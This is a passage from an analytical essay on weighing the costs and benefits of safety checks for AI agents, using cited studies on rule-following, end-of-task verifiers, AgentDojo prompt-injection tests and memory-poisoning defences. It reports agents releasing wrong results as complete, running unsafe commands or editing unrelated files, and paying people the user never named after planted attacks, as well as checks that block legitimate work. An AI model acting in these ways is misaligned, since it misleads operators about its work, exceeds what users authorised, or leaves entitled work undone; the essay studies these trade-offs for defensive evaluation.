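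Reviewers also judged what the rules had changed in each of the 300 runs. The rules prevented a bad action in 129 runs, although the agent also left some legitimate work undone in 29 of these. They had an adverse effect in another 32 runs, where the agent left legitimate work undone in 25, took a new bad action in 6 and did both in 1. The reviewers saw no effect in the other 139 runs.

On balance, the rules prevented bad actions in 122 runs (129 − 7) and caused legitimate work to be lost in 55. If all the bad actions were equally serious, the rules would be worth having as long as preventing one was worth at least 45% of the legitimate work lost in a run (55/122). But the bad actions ranged from editing unrelated files to running unsafe commands, so the totals alone don't show whether the rules were worth having. The reviewers could also tell which runs had the rules, which may have influenced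 their judgements. The rules were only written instructions, so a check that blocks actions might give different results.

### Wrong results released as right

A check at the end of a task can prevent harm without changing the success rate. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, studied such a check as part of an agent's harness, the software around the model that supplies plans, runs tools and checks the work. They use the term "false pass" for a wrong result that the system accepts as complete.

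Their verifier worked in the retail shop. After the agent finished, the same model read up to the last eight messages and judged whether the task was complete. It could not look at the database or send the agent back to work. It rejected 83 of 137 wrong results and 16 of 92 correct ones, which cut false passes from 57.2% of runs to 21.0%. The verifier could not change the success rate because it ran after the benchmark had scored the result.

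The verifier couldn't undo anything either, so if the agent had refunded the wrong order, the refund stood. Avoiding a false pass is therefore worth only what someone gains by learning of the error, such as a chance to correct the refund before the customer relies on it. A check that blocks the wrong refund prevents the whole loss.

### The break-even loss

Zhang and colleagues combine successes, false passes and costs in one formula. Compared with the plain agent, the value that a check adds per task is

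net value = *V*·Δ*S* + *L*·Δ*F* − Δ*C*.

Here *V* is the value of a success and Δ*S* is the change in the success rate, or net effect. *L* is the loss from one false pass, Δ*F* is the reduction in the share of tasks that end in a false pass, and Δ*C* is the added cost per task. The check breaks even when *L*·Δ*F* equals Δ*C* − *V*·Δ*S*. If the check does reduce false passes, dividing by Δ*F* gives the break-even loss:

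*L\** = (Δ*C* − *V*·Δ*S*)/Δ*F*.

Suppose a success is worth $10, and a check lowers the success rate by 1 percentage point, lowers the false-pass rate by 3 points and costs $0.20 per task to run. The lost successes cost another 10 × 0.01 = $0.10 per task, for a total of $0.30. The check is therefore worth having if a false pass costs more than 0.30/0.03 = $10. If the check lowered the false-pass rate by only 0.3 points, a false pass would have to cost more than $100.

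In the retail shop, Zhang and colleagues also tested a full harness that added a prewritten plan, repairs, memory and restrictions on tool use to the verifier. On tasks that require a change to the database, the full harness lowered success by 4.1 points and false passes by 49.8 points, and cost an extra 9 cents per task. Its break-even loss was $0.27 if a success is worth $1 and $1.84 if it is worth $20. The verifier alone reduced false passes almost as much, by 48.4 points, for less than a cent.

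These thresholds are low because the plain agent released a wrong result as correct in more than half of its runs. A better agent makes fewer false passes, so the same check prevents fewer of them and the break-even loss rises.

The formula as the study uses it also leaves out the loss from withholding correct results, because it still counts them as successes. The retail verifier withheld 16 correct results for every 83 false passes it prevented. If a withheld result is worth nothing, and the verifier's small running cost is ignored, the verifier breaks even when the loss from a false pass is 16/83, or about a fifth, of the value of a success. In a small airline test, it withheld 7 correct results and 25 wrong ones, which raises the break-even loss to 28% of that value. If staff review the withheld results and release the correct ones, the operator loses less but has to pay for the reviews.

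### When preventing harm costs legitimate work

The formula also works for other kinds of harm if *F* is the number of those harms instead of false passes. Yu and colleagues tested their method on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants an attacker's instructions in the material an agent reads. Its rules mainly restrict changes, messages and payments to targets the user has named. In the banking tests, the agent may also pay anyone in the account's transaction history.

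The table shows the results and a break-even loss calculated from them. The calculation assumes that 1% of tasks contain an attack, a figure invented for illustration. Per task, the restrictions then save *L* × 0.01 × (the drop in successful attacks) and lose *V* × 0.99 × (the drop in completed tasks).

| Setting | Successful attacks, without → with the rules | Legitimate tasks completed, without → with the rules | Break-even loss per attack |
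|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% | 18 × *V* |
| Slack (team messaging) | 70.5% → 0% | 90.5% → 14.3% | 107 × *V* |
| Travel booking | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% | 77 × *V* |
| Email, calendar and files | 7.3% → 0% | 87.5% → 65.0% | 305 × *V* |

The rules reduced legitimate work on Slack by 76 points because tasks there often require the agent to find something by reading. For example, a user may ask for a summary of an article that a colleague posted, without giving the link. The rule cannot distinguish that link from one planted by an attacker.

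Each prevented attack comes with a larger loss of legitimate work on email, calendar and files than on Slack. The total loss there is much smaller, but few attacks succeeded without the rules, so the rules had few to prevent. The banking and travel figures are uncertain because their losses of legitimate work could be due to chance. The calculation also leaves out any effect on the user's own task during an attack.

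A check on an agent's memory can involve the same trade-off. *Before It Persists* (Pandey, 2026) describes SAGE-Mem, which stores what an agent observes as evidence but treats it as established only if it has enough independent support and nothing contradicts it. In a test with attacks on the agent's memory, no poisoned entries got in at a cautious setting. But the agent completed only 46.0% of legitimate work, compared with 64.2% under a defence that acts when the agent retrieves a memory. If SAGE-Mem prevented one more harm per hundred tasks than that defence, the harm would have to be about 18 times as bad as a success is good to justify the lost work.

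A check can stop false entries without lowering success that much. BrowseGuard, a version of the same idea for web browsing, blocked all 388 attempts to overwrite an answer. Its task score was 0.155 under attack and 0.160 without one, though scores this low had little room to fall.

It isn't always obvious which of a check's errors is the dangerous one. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (O'Hare, 2026) considers firms that share a published rule and add exceptions based on their own private records. One such rule limits the voltage of transistors in spacecraft. It allows 72 volts for a particular part, but in one test, parts began to fail just above 65 volts. A firm with that test record could propose a stricter limit.

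O'Hare's check, called an evidence gate, lets a proposal through only if it corrects enough of the firm's records and the improvement is unlikely to come from random errors in them. In a test on synthetic data, the gate lowered accuracy by 1.3 points (1.0 to 1.5). In return, it let few false exceptions through when the published rule was right and 10% of the records had the wrong outcome. The firms' learning programs proposed one in 4.3% of cases at a looser setting and 0.2% at a stricter one. When O'Hare shuffled the outcomes so that they bore no relation to the items, the gate passed proposals in 76% and 46% of cases, far above the 10% limit O'Hare had set in advance.

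Every exception in this system makes the rule stricter, so letting a false one through means rejecting some good parts. Blocking a true exception could leave a part approved at a voltage that destroys it. If that error is much worse, a cautious operator might want a looser check or none at all.

### Harms too rare for a trial

The formula requires a measured Δ*F*, which a trial can't provide if the harm is too rare to occur during it. Suppose the harm occurs independently in each task with probability *q*. The chance of seeing none in *n* tasks is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *q* gives the highest rate compatible with a trial with no harm at 95% confidence. For large *n*, this rate is about 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

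If no harm occurs in a trial of 1,000 tasks, the harm could still occur in up to 0.3% of tasks. Suppose a check costs $0.20 per task, has no effect on success and would prevent a harm of $10,000. It pays for itself if the harm would otherwise occur more than once in 50,000 tasks. At the upper limit of 0.3%, the check would save an average of $30 per task, or 150 times its cost. Showing that the harm is too rare to justify the check would take about 150,000 tasks without a case.

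A clean trial doesn't show that the check is worth having either, since the true rate of harm could be zero. An evaluator can learn more by provoking the harm on purpose and separately estimating how often the provocation occurs in real use. AgentDojo provokes the harm by putting an attack in every run of its attack tests. The frequency estimate matters just as much. If one banking task in 10,000 contains an attack, instead of one in 100, the break-even loss rises from 18 to about 1,800 times the value of a success. Estimates of attack frequency may be poor, so an operator should test whether the decision changes within the plausible range.

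The 3/*n* limit also applies to provoked tests. In the banking tests, none of 288 attacks succeeded against the rules, which is compatible with a true success rate as high as about 1%. The uncertainty is greater than this limit suggests because the 288 runs combine just 16 tasks with 9 attacks and are not independent.

### Do prevented violations count in themselves?

There is a good case for valuing a prevented violation even when the task would have ended correctly, because a rule may protect something that the final result doesn't show. If an agent makes a change without asking a customer, she loses her say in it, even if she would have agreed. A company may also be legally required to follow a procedure, whatever the outcome. And some harms appear long after the evaluation ends, as when an agent sends a private address to the wrong person.

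Without an estimate of severity, a count of violations favors checks that fire often. In the retail shop, the rule that requires the customer's confirmation accounted for 84% of the 208 blocks, so a plain count would rank it far above the rule that the agent must first verify the customer's identity. But a missing second "yes" from a customer who has already discussed the change may matter much less than a single change to a stranger's order.

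The banking tests illustrate how much severity matters. The rules stopped every payment to the attacker but allowed payments to anyone in the account's history, and some attacks led the agent to pay such people when the user had not asked it to. With gemma-4-26B, this happened in 8 of 288 runs and moved $710. With Llama-3.3-70B, it happened in 11 of 140 runs and moved $41,250, including $40,000 in one task. The rate was about three times as high with Llama-3.3-70B, but the average amount moved per attacked run was about 120 times as high.

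An operator can account for severity by splitting *L*·Δ*F* into a separate term for each kind of violation, each with its own loss, and setting the losses before the test. A violation that matters in itself then has a loss above zero even if it never changes a result. Rough estimates can still be useful. If a missing confirmation costs $0.05 and a change to a stranger's order costs $500, preventing 200 missing confirmations is worth $10 and preventing two such changes is worth $1,000.

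An organisation may be unwilling to put a price on violating some rules. It can instead set a maximum violation rate and, among the checks that meet it, choose the one with the smallest combined loss of money and successes. If the limit is one violation in 1,000 tasks, the organisation needs about 3,000 independent test tasks without a violation to show that a check meets it.
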